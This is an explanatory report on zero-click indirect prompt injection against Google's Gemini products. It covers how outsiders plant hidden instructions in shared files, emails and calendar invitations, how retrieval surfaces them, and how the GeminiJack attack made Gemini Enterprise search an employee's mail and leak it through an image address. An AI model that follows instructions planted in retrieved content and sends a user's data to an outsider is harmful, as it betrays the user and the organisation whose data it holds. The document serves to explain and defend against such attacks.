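# Zero-click data theft through shared files in Google Workspace and Gemini Enterprise

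## What is zero-click data theft through a shared file?

Zero-click data theft through a shared file is an attack on an AI assistant that can read its user's documents and mail. An outsider writes instructions for the assistant into something the victim will receive, such as a document, an email or a calendar invitation. When the victim later asks the assistant an ordinary question, the assistant reads the outsider's item while answering, follows its instructions, and sends other material from the victim's account to the outsider. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on several products built on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and Google has changed those products in response.

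Suppose a catering supplier shares a document called "Revised budget" with a clerk in a hotel's finance office. Most of it is a price list, but one paragraph, in white type on a white page, contains instructions for Gemini to search the reader's mail for messages about rival caterers and put what it finds into the web address of an image. The clerk never opens the document. A week later, the clerk asks Gemini to summarise the quarter's budgets. Gemini searches the clerk's files, picks out the supplier's document as relevant and reads all of it, including the white paragraph. Its answer summarises the budgets correctly and ends with a tiny image. To display the image, the clerk's browser requests it from the supplier's server, and the address in that request contains what Gemini found in the clerk's mail. The clerk sees only a useful summary, perhaps with a broken image at the bottom.

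### Why Gemini follows instructions in a document

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. That text is the context window, and it holds the user's question, the instructions Google wrote for the assistant, and whatever the assistant has retrieved. Different people wrote these parts and deserve different amounts of trust, but the model receives them as one sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score a CV. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, the model may follow that instruction.

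Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the form's contents separately from the command, so that the database never executes them. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can put markers around a retrieved document, or warn the model not to take orders from it, and David C accepts that this makes attacks harder. But the markers and warnings are more text for the model to weigh, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes them as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem as completely as the database one, and compares the model to a deputy whom outsiders can always confuse. In this case, the supplier has no right to read the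 clerk's mail but can exploit Gemini's right to read it by writing instructions to Gemini.

This attack is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content that a language model reads on a user's behalf, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The paper compares a model reading retrieved text to a computer running a stranger's code. The text that carries the attacker's instructions, here the white paragraph, is called the payload.

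A model that reads a payload does not always follow it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes strictly between the two events, and measured rates of compliance vary widely. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a single planted email to get GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to send out a user's secret login keys in about 80% of trials of one workflow. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran 104 cases with a different set of payloads and could not confirm any hijackings, even with their defence switched off. The experiments differ in model, wording and test for success, so neither figure is much of a guide to how often Gemini would comply.

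### Delivery, retrieval and exit

Besides the model's compliance, a theft requires three things. The outsider's content must reach a place that Gemini searches. Gemini must retrieve that content while it can also read private data. And the account must have an open exfiltration channel, meaning a route by which data can leave.

Delivering the file is usually the easy part of the attack. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) studies attacks on Gemini through emails, invitations and shared files. It assumes an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send something to it, but has no stolen password or special equipment.

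Getting a payload retrieved is harder than it looks. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. In the common design, software turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the question's embedding with each passage's, usually by cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which runs from −1 to 1. The highest-scoring items go into the context window. Chang and colleagues took the top five, so a payload reached the context window only if no more than four other items scored higher.

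When Chang and colleagues planted malicious instructions, with no other text added, in 11 standard test collections and asked natural questions, the search never returned the instructions. An instruction to send out someone's keys does not resemble a question about travel expenses, so the attacker must add text that matches the expected question. An optimised string of as few as ten tokens was enough, and it cost as little as $0.21 per target question. With that string added, the search returned the instructions nearly every time.

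None of those experiments used Gemini, and an attacker may not need such elaborate methods. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that GeminiJack, an attack Noma Security demonstrated on Google's enterprise search product in 2025, could start with a document about budgets and an employee asking to see the budgets. For some questions, the attacker's text doesn't have to compete with other results on relevance. If someone asks for this week's meetings, a stranger's invitation comes back because of its date.

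How much an attacker can steal depends on what else Gemini can access when it reads the file. If Gemini had read the supplier's document in a session without access to mail, it could not have followed the white paragraph's instruction to fetch messages.

The image is the exfiltration channel in the hotel example. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) also counts links that a user might click and any tool that can send a request over the internet. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a similar list of ingredients: private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. That list describes what a system can do, whereas delivery, retrieval and exit describe what has to happen in a particular attack. The work of Chang and colleagues is a good reason to count retrieval as a separate hurdle.

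The theft fails if any of the three is missing. The file does nothing if it never arrives or if Gemini never retrieves it. If every exit is closed, the stolen mail appears only in an answer on the clerk's own screen. Stopping the model from following the payload would also work, but nobody knows how to guarantee that, so David C advises designers to put more effort into ordinary software limits on what the system can do. Willison observes that vendors have usually responded to a reported attack by closing the exit it used. This is quick and effective, but the model remains just as likely to follow the next payload, which could steal data if there is another exit.

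### Four products with similar names

Google sells several things under the Gemini name, and they do not read the same data.

| Product | What it can read | Who chooses the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, the general chatbot on web and mobile | The user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar, once connected, as well as the web | The user |
| Gemini in Workspace, the assistant inside Gmail, Docs and the other office apps | Mail, files and events in the user's Workspace account | The account's own access rights set the limit |
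| Gemini Enterprise, a company-wide search and agent product | Workspace data and other company systems, among them Outlook, SharePoint and Teams | The organisation's administrators |
| Vertex AI Search, a kit for building search engines | Websites and company data, including records from Jira, Confluence and Salesforce | The developers who build the search |

Gemini Enterprise gives an attacker the widest access to company secrets. An organisation chooses the data sources in advance, and the system then has standing access to them for every user's questions, according to Noma researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The Gemini app has access to less company data but can take more kinds of action. Nassi and colleagues describe a central model that calls on separate agents for mail, calendar, files and home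 appliances, and on Android phones it can open other apps.

Older reports are easy to misread because Google has renamed the product. Google launched it in December 2024 as Agentspace, a way to connect Gemini to a company's data wherever the company keeps it (Google, 2024). *Check out the latest features from Google Agentspace at Google Cloud Next* (Pai, 2025), written by a Google vice president, still used that name in spring 2025. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (Kurian, 2025) announced the new name on 9 October 2025, and Google then added notes to its older posts explaining that Agentspace had become part of Gemini Enterprise. Google was therefore still selling the product as Agentspace when Noma reported GeminiJack in June 2025, although the articles that followed in December all call it Gemini Enterprise.

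Vertex AI Search is also now called Agent Search, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Google turned its Vertex AI platform into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at its 2026 Cloud Next conference, as THE Journal's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reported. That platform is for developers, while Gemini Enterprise is the product that employees use. The text below uses the older name, Vertex AI Search, because the published accounts of GeminiJack use it.

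A fix to one of these products may not protect another. On 13 June 2025, Google explained in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak, a recent image-based attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, did not apply to it. But Google defined "Gemini" in that post as Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. In the same month, Noma reported GeminiJack, which took data out of the enterprise product through an image. Google's statement may have been accurate for the two products it named, but a customer of the enterprise product could have wrongly concluded that they were protected too. Similarly, Nassi and colleagues tested the Gemini app and Google Assistant but not the enterprise product, so their findings may not apply to it.

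Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google completely separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise after GeminiJack, so the two products no longer share the components that the attack exploited.

### What "zero-click" means

The hotel clerk didn't click on anything the supplier had sent, but nothing would have happened if the clerk hadn't asked Gemini a question. People disagree about whether that counts as zero-click.

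Security vendors generally call an attack zero-click even if a user's ordinary query triggers it. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that Noma uses the term because the attack runs automatically when the target does a routine search. SecurityWeek goes further and says GeminiJack requires no user interaction, although the same article later describes an employee asking about budgets. Academics also use the term this loosely, as when Chang and colleagues write of "zero user interaction" in an attack that begins with a user's question.

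Nassi and colleagues are more careful. They score the interaction an attack needs from 0 to 3, and a higher score means that the victim has to do less:

- 3: nothing at all, which they call a 0-click attack
- 2: something people do often, such as asking for recent emails or the next meetings
- 1: something less frequent, and their example is asking for recent Google Docs
- 0: extensive involvement, such as typing in personal details

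Nearly all of the researchers' attacks score 2. They call these "1/2-click" attacks because the victim has to act, but they note that the average user checks mail and meetings several times a day. Attacks through shared files are a little harder to score. A payload triggered when someone asks for recent documents scores 1, according to their example. One triggered by a question about budgets could score 1 or 2, depending on how often people in that office ask.

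Whether an attack is called "zero-click" makes little difference to their estimate of its risk. They average six factors to get a likelihood, and interaction is one of them, so raising an attack's interaction score from 2 to 3 adds only a sixth of a point. The attacks that score 2 are already in the top band, "very likely".

The distinction matters more in official severity ratings, because the common scoring system, CVSS, long had only two options for user interaction, required or none. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both chose "none" for EchoLeak, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), though their overall scores differed (9.3 and 7.5 out of 10). Yet the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) shows that the attack assumed a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot something. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*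 explains that version 4 divides required interaction into passive, such as a routine login, and active, such as switching off a security feature. An everyday question to Gemini looks much more like the routine login.

Reddy and Gujral also apply the term "zero-click" to how the data leaves. In one version of EchoLeak, Copilot's answer contained a link, and the data left only if the victim clicked it. They call that version not yet zero-click and keep the term for the version in which an image loaded by itself. This suggests that most people who use the term mean that the victim never has to act on anything the attacker supplied. The term is useful because the standard advice about not opening suspicious files gives no protection against such an attack.

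In this report, a zero-click attack is one that needs no click, download or approval from the victim, so an attack that depends on the victim following a link does not qualify. In most cases, the victim must still ask Gemini an ordinary question.

Future attacks may not even need the user to ask a question. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* for September 2026 mention agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event. If such an agent read a payload and followed it while its owner was asleep, the attack would score the full 3.

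## How does content from a stranger reach Gemini?

A stranger needs no permission to put text into most Google accounts. Gmail takes mail from anyone, Drive lists a file once someone shares it with the owner, and Calendar, on its most open setting, adds events the owner has never accepted. Whether Gemini then reads the text depends on what the owner asks and where Gemini searches.

### Files in Drive

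When someone shares a file directly with a user, Drive adds it to the user's "Shared with me" list without the user having to accept or open it. According to Google's *Find files shared with you in Drive*, a file shared by link joins the list only after the user has opened the link. An outsider who wants to put a file in someone's Drive will therefore share it with that person's email address.

The controls that Google gives users mostly work after the file has arrived. Google warns that a file removed from "Shared with me" may still turn up in Drive search. If the user reports it as spam instead, it will no longer appear in search, according to Google's *Mark or unmark spam in Drive*, and Drive deletes it after 30 days. Automatic classifiers also send files to the spam folder if they are very likely to be unwanted. Users can also block a person, a feature that Google (2021) introduced to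 deal with spam and abuse. Blocking removes everything that person has shared and stops them from sharing more. It does not work on people in the user's own domain, so it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

Administrators of accounts managed by a company or school can act earlier. Google lets them turn external sharing on, turn it off or limit it to approved domains. Turning it off stops employees from sharing files with outsiders, but blocking files that outsiders share with employees is an additional choice, which an organisation thinking only about leaks could easily miss.

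Google's guide for administrators does not say whether external sharing is on by default. A guide from BetterCloud, a company that sells tools for managing office software, lists it as on, but that guide dates from when Workspace was called Google Apps. For companies with an approved list of domains, BetterCloud also recommended an option it called low-risk, which let staff open outsiders' documents but share their own only with the listed domains. That advice was reasonable when only people read the documents, but it looks worse now that an assistant with access to the rest of the account may read them too.

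By default, Drive also puts an "External" label on files that outsiders own or can access. The label might make an employee hesitate before opening a file, but the hotel clerk in the earlier example never looked at the supplier's document.

### Invitations in Calendar

Calendar gives users more say in advance. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings:

- **From everyone:** Calendar adds every invitation that someone sends directly to the user's address.
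- **Only if the sender is known:** Calendar adds the event if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has dealt with the user before. Other invitations arrive only as email.
- **When I respond to the invitation in email:** Calendar adds nothing until the user replies.

On managed accounts, the default setting for adding invitations to Google Calendar is "From everyone", according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, which summarizes an August 2026 Google announcement. Before that month, administrators could choose a different default, but any employee could override it, according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*. Administrators can now decide which of the three settings employees may choose.

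Some institutions had already changed the default to known senders. Mount Holyoke College did so on 1 December 2025 (*Manage Google Calendar to block spam*), and Brown University followed in 2026. In *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*, Grossi (2026) explained to Brown's staff that strangers' invitations were getting past the university's email security, often with no accompanying email. Grossi writes that a stranger's event appears once the user approves it, but Mount Holyoke lists "no" among the replies that add it. If Mount Holyoke is right, declining an invitation also puts the event on the user's calendar.

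The default for personal accounts is unclear. Google introduced the known-sender setting as an option in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). A year later, 9to5Google reported that Google was emailing users to promote it, which suggests it was not yet everyone's default. But according to *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, Calendar by default adds events only from people the user has interacted with. Google's current help page does not resolve this. Users can check their own setting under "Add invitations to my calendar" in Calendar's event settings.

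The known-sender setting is useful but has two gaps. A stranger's invitation still arrives by email, so its text is in the account even though the event is not on the calendar. It is also easy to count as a known sender. The hotel's catering supplier would qualify, and so might anyone who had started a correspondence with the user.

Changing the setting affects only new invitations. To remove an unwanted invitation already on the calendar, a user can block its organiser, which also blocks that person in Drive and Chat. Google (2026) announced in August that blocking removes the current event automatically. Elsewhere, Google says that existing invitations remain and users must delete them by hand, so it is safer to check that the event is gone.

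### Mail in Gmail

Email is the simplest route, since anyone who knows an address can send it a message. Gmail's spam filter runs on both personal and managed accounts. Workspace administrators can make the filter stricter or exempt chosen senders from it. Users can block an address or report a message as phishing.

However, a spam filter does not require the recipient to approve a sender. A message that looks like normal business correspondence will usually reach the inbox, and an attacker can put a payload in a plausible price list. Google does not say in its guidance on prompt injection whether Gemini searches the Spam folder, so it is unclear whether Gemini can also read messages that the filter catches.

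That guidance also tells users to be careful with Drive files and other content shared by people they don't know. This helps a user decide whether to ask Gemini about a particular file, but it does little for someone who asks a general question and lets Gemini choose the files.

### How a stranger's item comes to match a question

Once the item is delivered, Gemini can access it but still has to find it. Google advises users of the Gemini app to name the service they want searched and to use keywords from the content. Google's sample questions also identify items by title, author or date, or as the most recent of their kind. Drive's own search accepts similar descriptions, such as Google's example of a PDF about marketing strategy that a colleague emailed last week.

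An outsider controls most of these things, because they choose the title, write the text and decide when to send it. If the hotel clerk asks Gemini for the latest budget, a file called "Revised budget" that the supplier shared this morning fits the request better than the real budget from last month. The experiments by Chang and colleagues showed that wording matters too. A recent date helps less reliably, since Google warns that the Gemini app sometimes answers from an old email when there is a newer one.

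The outsider has less control over the user's habits. Google says that when Gemini searches for someone working in Docs or Drive, it uses that person's data and activity across Workspace to decide which results are most relevant. A stranger's file has no such history, which may lower its ranking, but Google does not disclose by how much. If the sources contain more text than fits in the context window, Gemini may base its answer on only part of that text.

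The payload also has to be in a form Gemini can read. Google says the Gemini app cannot read comments or images in Docs and Gmail, or pictures and videos in Drive. In Drive, that leaves the text of documents, spreadsheets, presentations and PDFs.

Gemini probably searches files that the recipient has never opened, though Google's help pages do not say so directly. "Shared with me" includes unopened files, and Drive's search covers files that other people have shared. When a user adds a file to a conversation by hand, Google requires permission to view it, which a direct share grants at once. Gemini almost certainly searches unread messages and unopened calendar invitations too, because an assistant that left them out would be of little use to someone asking what was new today.

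### HiddenLayer's banana documents

Martin and Yeung (2024) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, describe an early test of retrieval across accounts in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*. They had been placing payloads in the speaker notes of presentations and noticed that these sometimes also affected Gemini's answers in Drive, so they set up an experiment to find out why.

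They put two documents in the same Drive account. One was a rant about bananas. The other, which had the unrelated title "Chopin", contained a payload telling Gemini to answer any request for a summary with a five-line poem, in which the first words of the lines spelled out the chorus of a 1980s pop song. When they asked Gemini to summarise the banana document, it produced the poem. Gemini had read the second document, which the request did not mention, and followed the instructions in it.

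This seems to conflict with the later finding by Chang and colleagues that a payload with no matching text never came up in a search. The number of competing documents may explain the difference. Chang and colleagues used large test collections, but a search that passes on its five best matches will return almost anything from an account with only a few files. Martin and Yeung do not say how many files their account held. Their payload and their question also both mentioned summaries, which gave the search something to match.

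The second test used two accounts. Martin and Yeung shared the payload document, still titled "Chopin", with another account that had no file about bananas, and again asked Gemini for a summary of the banana document. This time Gemini correctly answered that there were no documents about bananas, but at the bottom of the side panel it offered to summarise the payload document. Gemini could evidently find a file that belonged to someone else, although it had not used the file in its answer.

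For the last test, the researchers created a document about bananas, renamed the shared file so that its title mentioned bananas, and asked Gemini for the summary again. This time the payload worked, apparently because of the new title, and an outsider's file changed what Gemini told the owner of a different account.

In this experiment, Martin and Yeung changed the title and added a banana document at the same time, and their description leaves it unclear which account held the new document. They do not report how many times they tried, or whether anyone had opened the shared file in the receiving account first. The payload produced a silly poem and did not steal anything. Google replied that the behaviour was intended, and SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google's Gemini AI Assistant* reported that no fixes were planned.

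Gemini now searches more of the account at once than it used to. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Drive for research & analysis*, a new conversation in Drive now searches Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar by default, and only web search is off. Someone who asks about a budget while looking at their files may therefore get an answer that draws on a stranger's email. On 26 August 2026, Google launched a similar assistant in Google Chat that can search Gmail, Drive and Calendar.

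Users can narrow the search in Drive by switching off "Let Gemini search for sources", or by leaving it on and unticking particular services. They can also build a project around files they have chosen. Gemini may then suggest other files, but Google says Gemini will not use them until the user adds them. A stranger's file could therefore appear as a suggestion without entering the context window. Most people asking a quick question will presumably keep the default settings.

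Martin and Yeung showed that a stranger's file can come up, but outsiders still have no measurement of how often this would happen in a real account with thousands of competing documents.

### When Gemini searches without being asked

So far the user has always asked about something in the account, such as a budget or a meeting. In personal accounts, Gemini may search mail and files even when the question mentions neither.

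This behaviour drew attention on 10 November 2026, when *gemini_files*, a GitHub repository by the anonymous user thisisme6598, reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News. *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises what the repository documents. On personal accounts with connected apps, casual questions set off searches of the user's files, even if the user has not typed "@Drive" or "@Gmail" to request a search. Sometimes Gemini retrieves nothing, sometimes it extracts a summary, and sometimes it puts the full text of an email or document into the conversation.

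The repository is weak evidence on its own. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026), a German blog post, points out that it consists of one text file without screenshots or logs. But Google confirms the main point. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants for an upcoming trip. Gemini might look through the user's emails for the hotel booking, the flight times and restaurants from earlier trips, although the question doesn't mention email. Google adds that Gemini works with summaries and excerpts, and that the "summary" of a short or especially relevant email or file may be the whole item. This fits the repository's description well.

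Another Google page seems to contradict this. Google tells users who connect Workspace to the Gemini app to ask for their Workspace content explicitly in every new conversation, for example by mentioning email or documents. The most likely explanation is that the two pages describe different features. The ordinary Workspace connection requires an explicit request, while Personal Intelligence, a newer feature that tailors answers to the user, can use Workspace content without one.

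Personal Intelligence is optional. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* states that connecting apps is off by default and that users choose which ones to connect. Once a user opts in, Google says, the feature is on in each new chat unless they turn it off. Google released it gradually, at first only to adults in the United States who paid for a Google AI plan and used Gemini in English. By November, the data Gemini could use included mail, files, events and payment methods from Google Wallet, according to Google.

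With automatic searching, a wider range of questions could trigger an attacker's payload. The planted text would no longer need to resemble a question about the victim's files. For example, Gemini might retrieve an email disguised as a hotel confirmation when the victim asked where to have dinner. This is an inference from how the feature works, and O'Shei reports no test of it. O'Shei is concerned about privacy, because Google now allows human reviewers to see some of what Gemini retrieves from personal accounts.

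A user can prevent these searches by turning Personal Intelligence off for a single chat or by disconnecting Workspace altogether. Deleting a suspicious email may not help immediately, because Google cautions that Gemini's answers can take days to reflect deletions from connected apps.

### How managed accounts differ

Personal Intelligence is not available to people who sign in with a work or school account. Google says that even the ordinary connection between the Gemini app and Workspace works only after an administrator enables it. So a casual question about restaurants should not cause the Gemini app to search an employee's mail.

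O'Shei describes business customers as shielded because their contracts bar Google from using their data for human review and training. Those contracts don't affect whether Gemini reads a stranger's file and follows the instructions in it.

Inside the Workspace apps, employees are about as exposed as everyone else. On both personal and eligible business plans, the assistant in Drive starts each new conversation with Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar switched on as sources. An employee has to ask it something but doesn't have to say where to look. If the administrator has also left Calendar on "From everyone" and allows files from outside, a stranger can place text in Drive, Gmail and Calendar without the employee accepting anything.

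## How did a shared document leak company data from Gemini Enterprise?

On 8 December 2025, the AI security company Noma Security published an attack that could take company data out of Gemini Enterprise, starting with just a shared document. Its research team, Noma Labs, named the attack GeminiJack. Noma said an email or a calendar invitation would work equally well, so an outsider could use any of the three.

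Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw, so nobody disputes that the attack worked. It is much less clear how much data the attack could take, which fault mattered most and what Google changed.

### From the planted document to the attacker's server

The attacker writes a normal-looking document that contains a payload. According to Noma's description, quoted in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025), the payload tells Gemini to search for terms such as "budget", "finance" or "acquisition" and to load the results into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The attacker then shares the document with someone at the company. Noma, quoted by SecurityWeek, says the attacker can do this without sending a notification, so the recipient may never learn that the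 file exists. In the email version, Paganini mentions the subject line as one place for the instructions.

The attack takes effect only when an employee searches for something that the attacker's document matches. Noma's examples are requests such as "Q4 Budget plans" and "show me our budgets". The attacker's document is also about budgets, so Gemini Enterprise retrieves it along with the company's real budget documents.

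After retrieving the payload, Gemini Enterprise could evidently search again. In the simplest form of RAG, the software searches once and the model can only write an answer from what came back, so a payload could leak only the passages retrieved alongside it. In Noma's account, Gemini treated the planted instructions as legitimate queries and ran them across Gmail, Calendar, Docs and any other Workspace source it had permission to use. SC Media gives the example of a payload containing a request for emails from the sales department. An employee's question about budgets could therefore bring back unrelated mail. The press accounts do not explain how this second search ran internally, for example whether the model called a search tool itself.

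Gemini then gives the employee the budget information, but its answer also contains an HTML image tag, a short piece of web code that makes a browser fetch a picture. As in the hotel example, the data leaves inside the address that the browser requests from the attacker's server, so the attack works even if the server has no picture. SC Media names EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, as a similar case.

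### Whose permissions the attack used

The attacker did not need a password, and Gemini did not have to open any file that the employee couldn't. Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told Calcalist that attackers sometimes "only need influence over something your trusted agent will consume".

| Step | Permission it used | Where the permission came from |
|---|---|---|
| Planting the item | An outsider's ability to share a file, send an email or issue an invitation | The company's settings for outside content |
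| The employee's search | The employee's login and access to the planted item | The company, and the attacker who shared the item |
| The second search | The same login, with the employee's access to mail, events and files | The company, whose administrators had connected those sources |
| Loading the image | The browser's ability to fetch pictures from other websites | Normal browser behaviour |

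Google Cloud's *Set up a Google Drive data store* supports the claim that searches run with the employee's own rights. According to the document, the user first authorises access to Drive, and Gemini Enterprise then sends each query to Drive's search interface. Gemini Enterprise rejects searches that use a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person, and searches by anyone outside the organisation. An outsider could not have asked the company's Gemini directly for its budgets, so the attacker had to wait for an employee to ask something.

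That guide describes the current product. Google Cloud's *Create a first-party data store*, written when the product was still called Agentspace, told administrators to connect Drive, Gmail and Calendar one at a time, and to set up access control for Gmail and Calendar before connecting them. It also offered an option, then in private preview, to index the company's Drive files under a super administrator's authority. With that option, the system could read more than any one employee could, so protection would have depended on filtering the results for each person. The accounts of GeminiJack do not specify which arrangement Noma tested.

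A customer's experiment is consistent with the documentation. In *Google Drive 'All' data store*, a post on Google's developer forum, the customer describes using a second user's account to ask an agent for a file that the data store's creator could not open. The agent found it, which shows that results don't depend on the creator's rights. It does not show that the second user was denied access to other people's files.

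If search results include only what the person searching has permission to see, a document shared with one person should come up only in that person's searches. Noma wrote that the theft could begin when "any employee" ran a standard search, which leaves out this limit. To reach more people, the attacker would have to share the document with a group or send it to many addresses. The potential loss also depends on the victim, since a finance director's account would give the attacker far more than an intern's.

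The access controls worked as Google designed them. They checked whether the employee was allowed to read each file, and the employee was. They could not detect that the request came from a stranger's document or that the answer would leave the company.

In its current guide, Google Cloud tells administrators to make documents accessible by putting them in a company-owned shared drive or giving ownership to someone in the company. This may mean that Gemini Enterprise skips files owned by outsiders, though Google does not say so directly. If it does skip them, the document version of the attack would now be harder, but email and invitations would still work. Administrators can also restrict the search to chosen folders or shared drives, which would exclude a file that an outsider had shared with one employee.

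### What Noma demonstrated

Noma published a video of the attack working. According to SC Media, it shows information leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment after a search through Vertex AI Search. Together with Google's confirmation, the video is good evidence that the full attack could succeed at least once.

The press accounts don't establish how often the attack would succeed. They give no success rate, number of attempts, or count of the genuine documents that competed with the planted one. They also don't specify whether Noma ran the complete attack through all three routes. A planted file is much easier to retrieve in a small test environment than in a company with thousands of budget files.

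How much data an attacker could take is also uncertain. In TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat*, Levi says that Noma extracted "lengthy emails" but did not check the maximum. Paganini goes much further, writing that a single injection could take years of email, a full calendar and entire document repositories. Security Boulevard's *Indirect Malicious Prompt Technique Targets Google Gemini Enterprise* also reports Levi as saying that an attacker could easily take whole repositories.

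It is hard to believe that one search could do this, because Gemini had to find the material, fit it into the context window and write it out as part of a web address. A long email would fit, but a company's archive would not. The attacker could get more over time, because the planted document stays in place and could work again whenever the employee asks a matching question. The attacker could also target a few valuable items. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have asked for documents containing "salary" or "API key", and an API key (a secret code that lets one program use another) is short enough to fit in a web address.

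According to Security Boulevard, a payload could also have instructed an agent to email files to an outside address. The other accounts describe only the image route. Google Cloud's release notes show that sending email through Gmail was released as a feature on 31 July 2025, eight weeks after Noma reported the flaw, so Noma's original tests probably did not include email.

The least reliable claim is about the number of victims. *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* (Ticong, 2025) states that the flaw affected millions of users but gives no figure or source. The claim may come from the size of Workspace's user base, but GeminiJack worked on Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, and only where an organisation had connected its Workspace data. Even for those organisations, "affected" is misleading if it suggests that they lost anything. *Google GeminiJack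 AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes the flaw as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage reported no actual harm.

Noma's demonstration concerned Workspace data, but TechNadu advises customers to review every connected source because the attack may also reach outside systems. A company that had connected its Outlook mail or Salesforce records might have exposed those too, although nobody has published a test of this.

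### Architectural weakness or missing filter?

Levi told TechNadu that the data got out because Google did not filter the HTML in Gemini's answers, so an image tag in an answer made the browser contact the attacker's server. A missing HTML filter is a conventional bug. Noma, however, said the flaw was not a conventional bug but "an architectural weakness in the way enterprise AI systems interpret information", meaning that Gemini Enterprise confused the content of documents with instructions.

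If Google had only added the filter, Gemini would still have followed the payload and searched the employee's mail, but the theft in Noma's video would have failed. Some payloads would probably still have worked if Google had instead tried to stop Gemini from mistaking document text for instructions.

Google's June 2025 statement about images in its other Gemini products shows that it also knew data could leak this way. Tenable researchers looking for ways around Google's defences noticed that Gemini had stopped displaying outside images and had changed how it handled links. Google seems to have blocked this kind of leak in some products but not in the one with the widest access to company data.

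Google may have wanted answers to include images. In March 2025, Google Cloud released a preview feature, available only to developers, that let an answer include an image from the customer's own data. That would be a reason not to ban all images, but a filter could have allowed the customer's images and blocked the rest.

The unfiltered HTML was therefore the decisive fault in the theft that Noma demonstrated. Noma's label better explains why a stranger could make Gemini search an employee's mail at all. Part of that explanation applies to every assistant built on a language model, so it cannot account for why this product leaked when others did not. Another part is specific to Gemini Enterprise, which had standing access to every source that administrators had connected and could start a new search after reading text from outside the company. Google chose that design and could have limited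 it, for example by preventing further searches once an answer included material from a stranger.

This part of Noma's argument has become stronger since June 2025. That July, Google Cloud gave Gemini the ability to send emails and create calendar events, and an image filter stops neither. From 17 November, employees had to click a button and authorise these actions for each data source before the assistant could use them. That protects employees who have not turned the actions on. For those who have, data could leave through an email or calendar event as well as an image.

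Levi told Security Boulevard that the only way to stop such attacks is to add a layer of security that analyses prompts. Noma, an AI security company, has a commercial interest in that claim. The extra layer may well be useful, but by Levi's own account of the missing filter, an ordinary change to how Google displayed answers would have stopped this attack.

### Five months to a repair

Noma found the flaw during a security assessment on 5 June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine also give June, but SecurityWeek dates the report to May and TechNadu to 6 May, probably because of how Noma wrote the date. Paganini prints it as "05/06/25", which an American reader would take to mean 6 May.

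According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google confirmed in August that it had received the report and began working with Noma on a fix. SC Media reports that the two companies had resolved the issue by November, and Noma published its findings in December.

Google Cloud announced the product's general availability on 31 July and relaunched it under its present name in October, both apparently before Google had finished repairing a flaw it knew about. Google may have put partial protections in place earlier, but none of the accounts mentions any. Paganini's statement that Google "quickly addressed the issue" is generous for a repair that took about five months. Ticong describes Google as still scrambling to contain the flaw on 11 December, but the fix was already in place by then.

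According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with the systems that index and retrieve documents. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-driven workflows or RAG capabilities as Gemini Enterprise.

Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search had been closely connected. According to Google Cloud's July 2025 release notes for Gemini Enterprise, Vertex AI Search looks for exact phrases in a company's data. According to the old Agentspace guide, it also connects to the company's Google Calendar. Separating the two products would stop a weakness in one from automatically affecting the other. It would not by itself make Gemini Enterprise safer, since Gemini Enterprise still has to retrieve documents and give them to a model.

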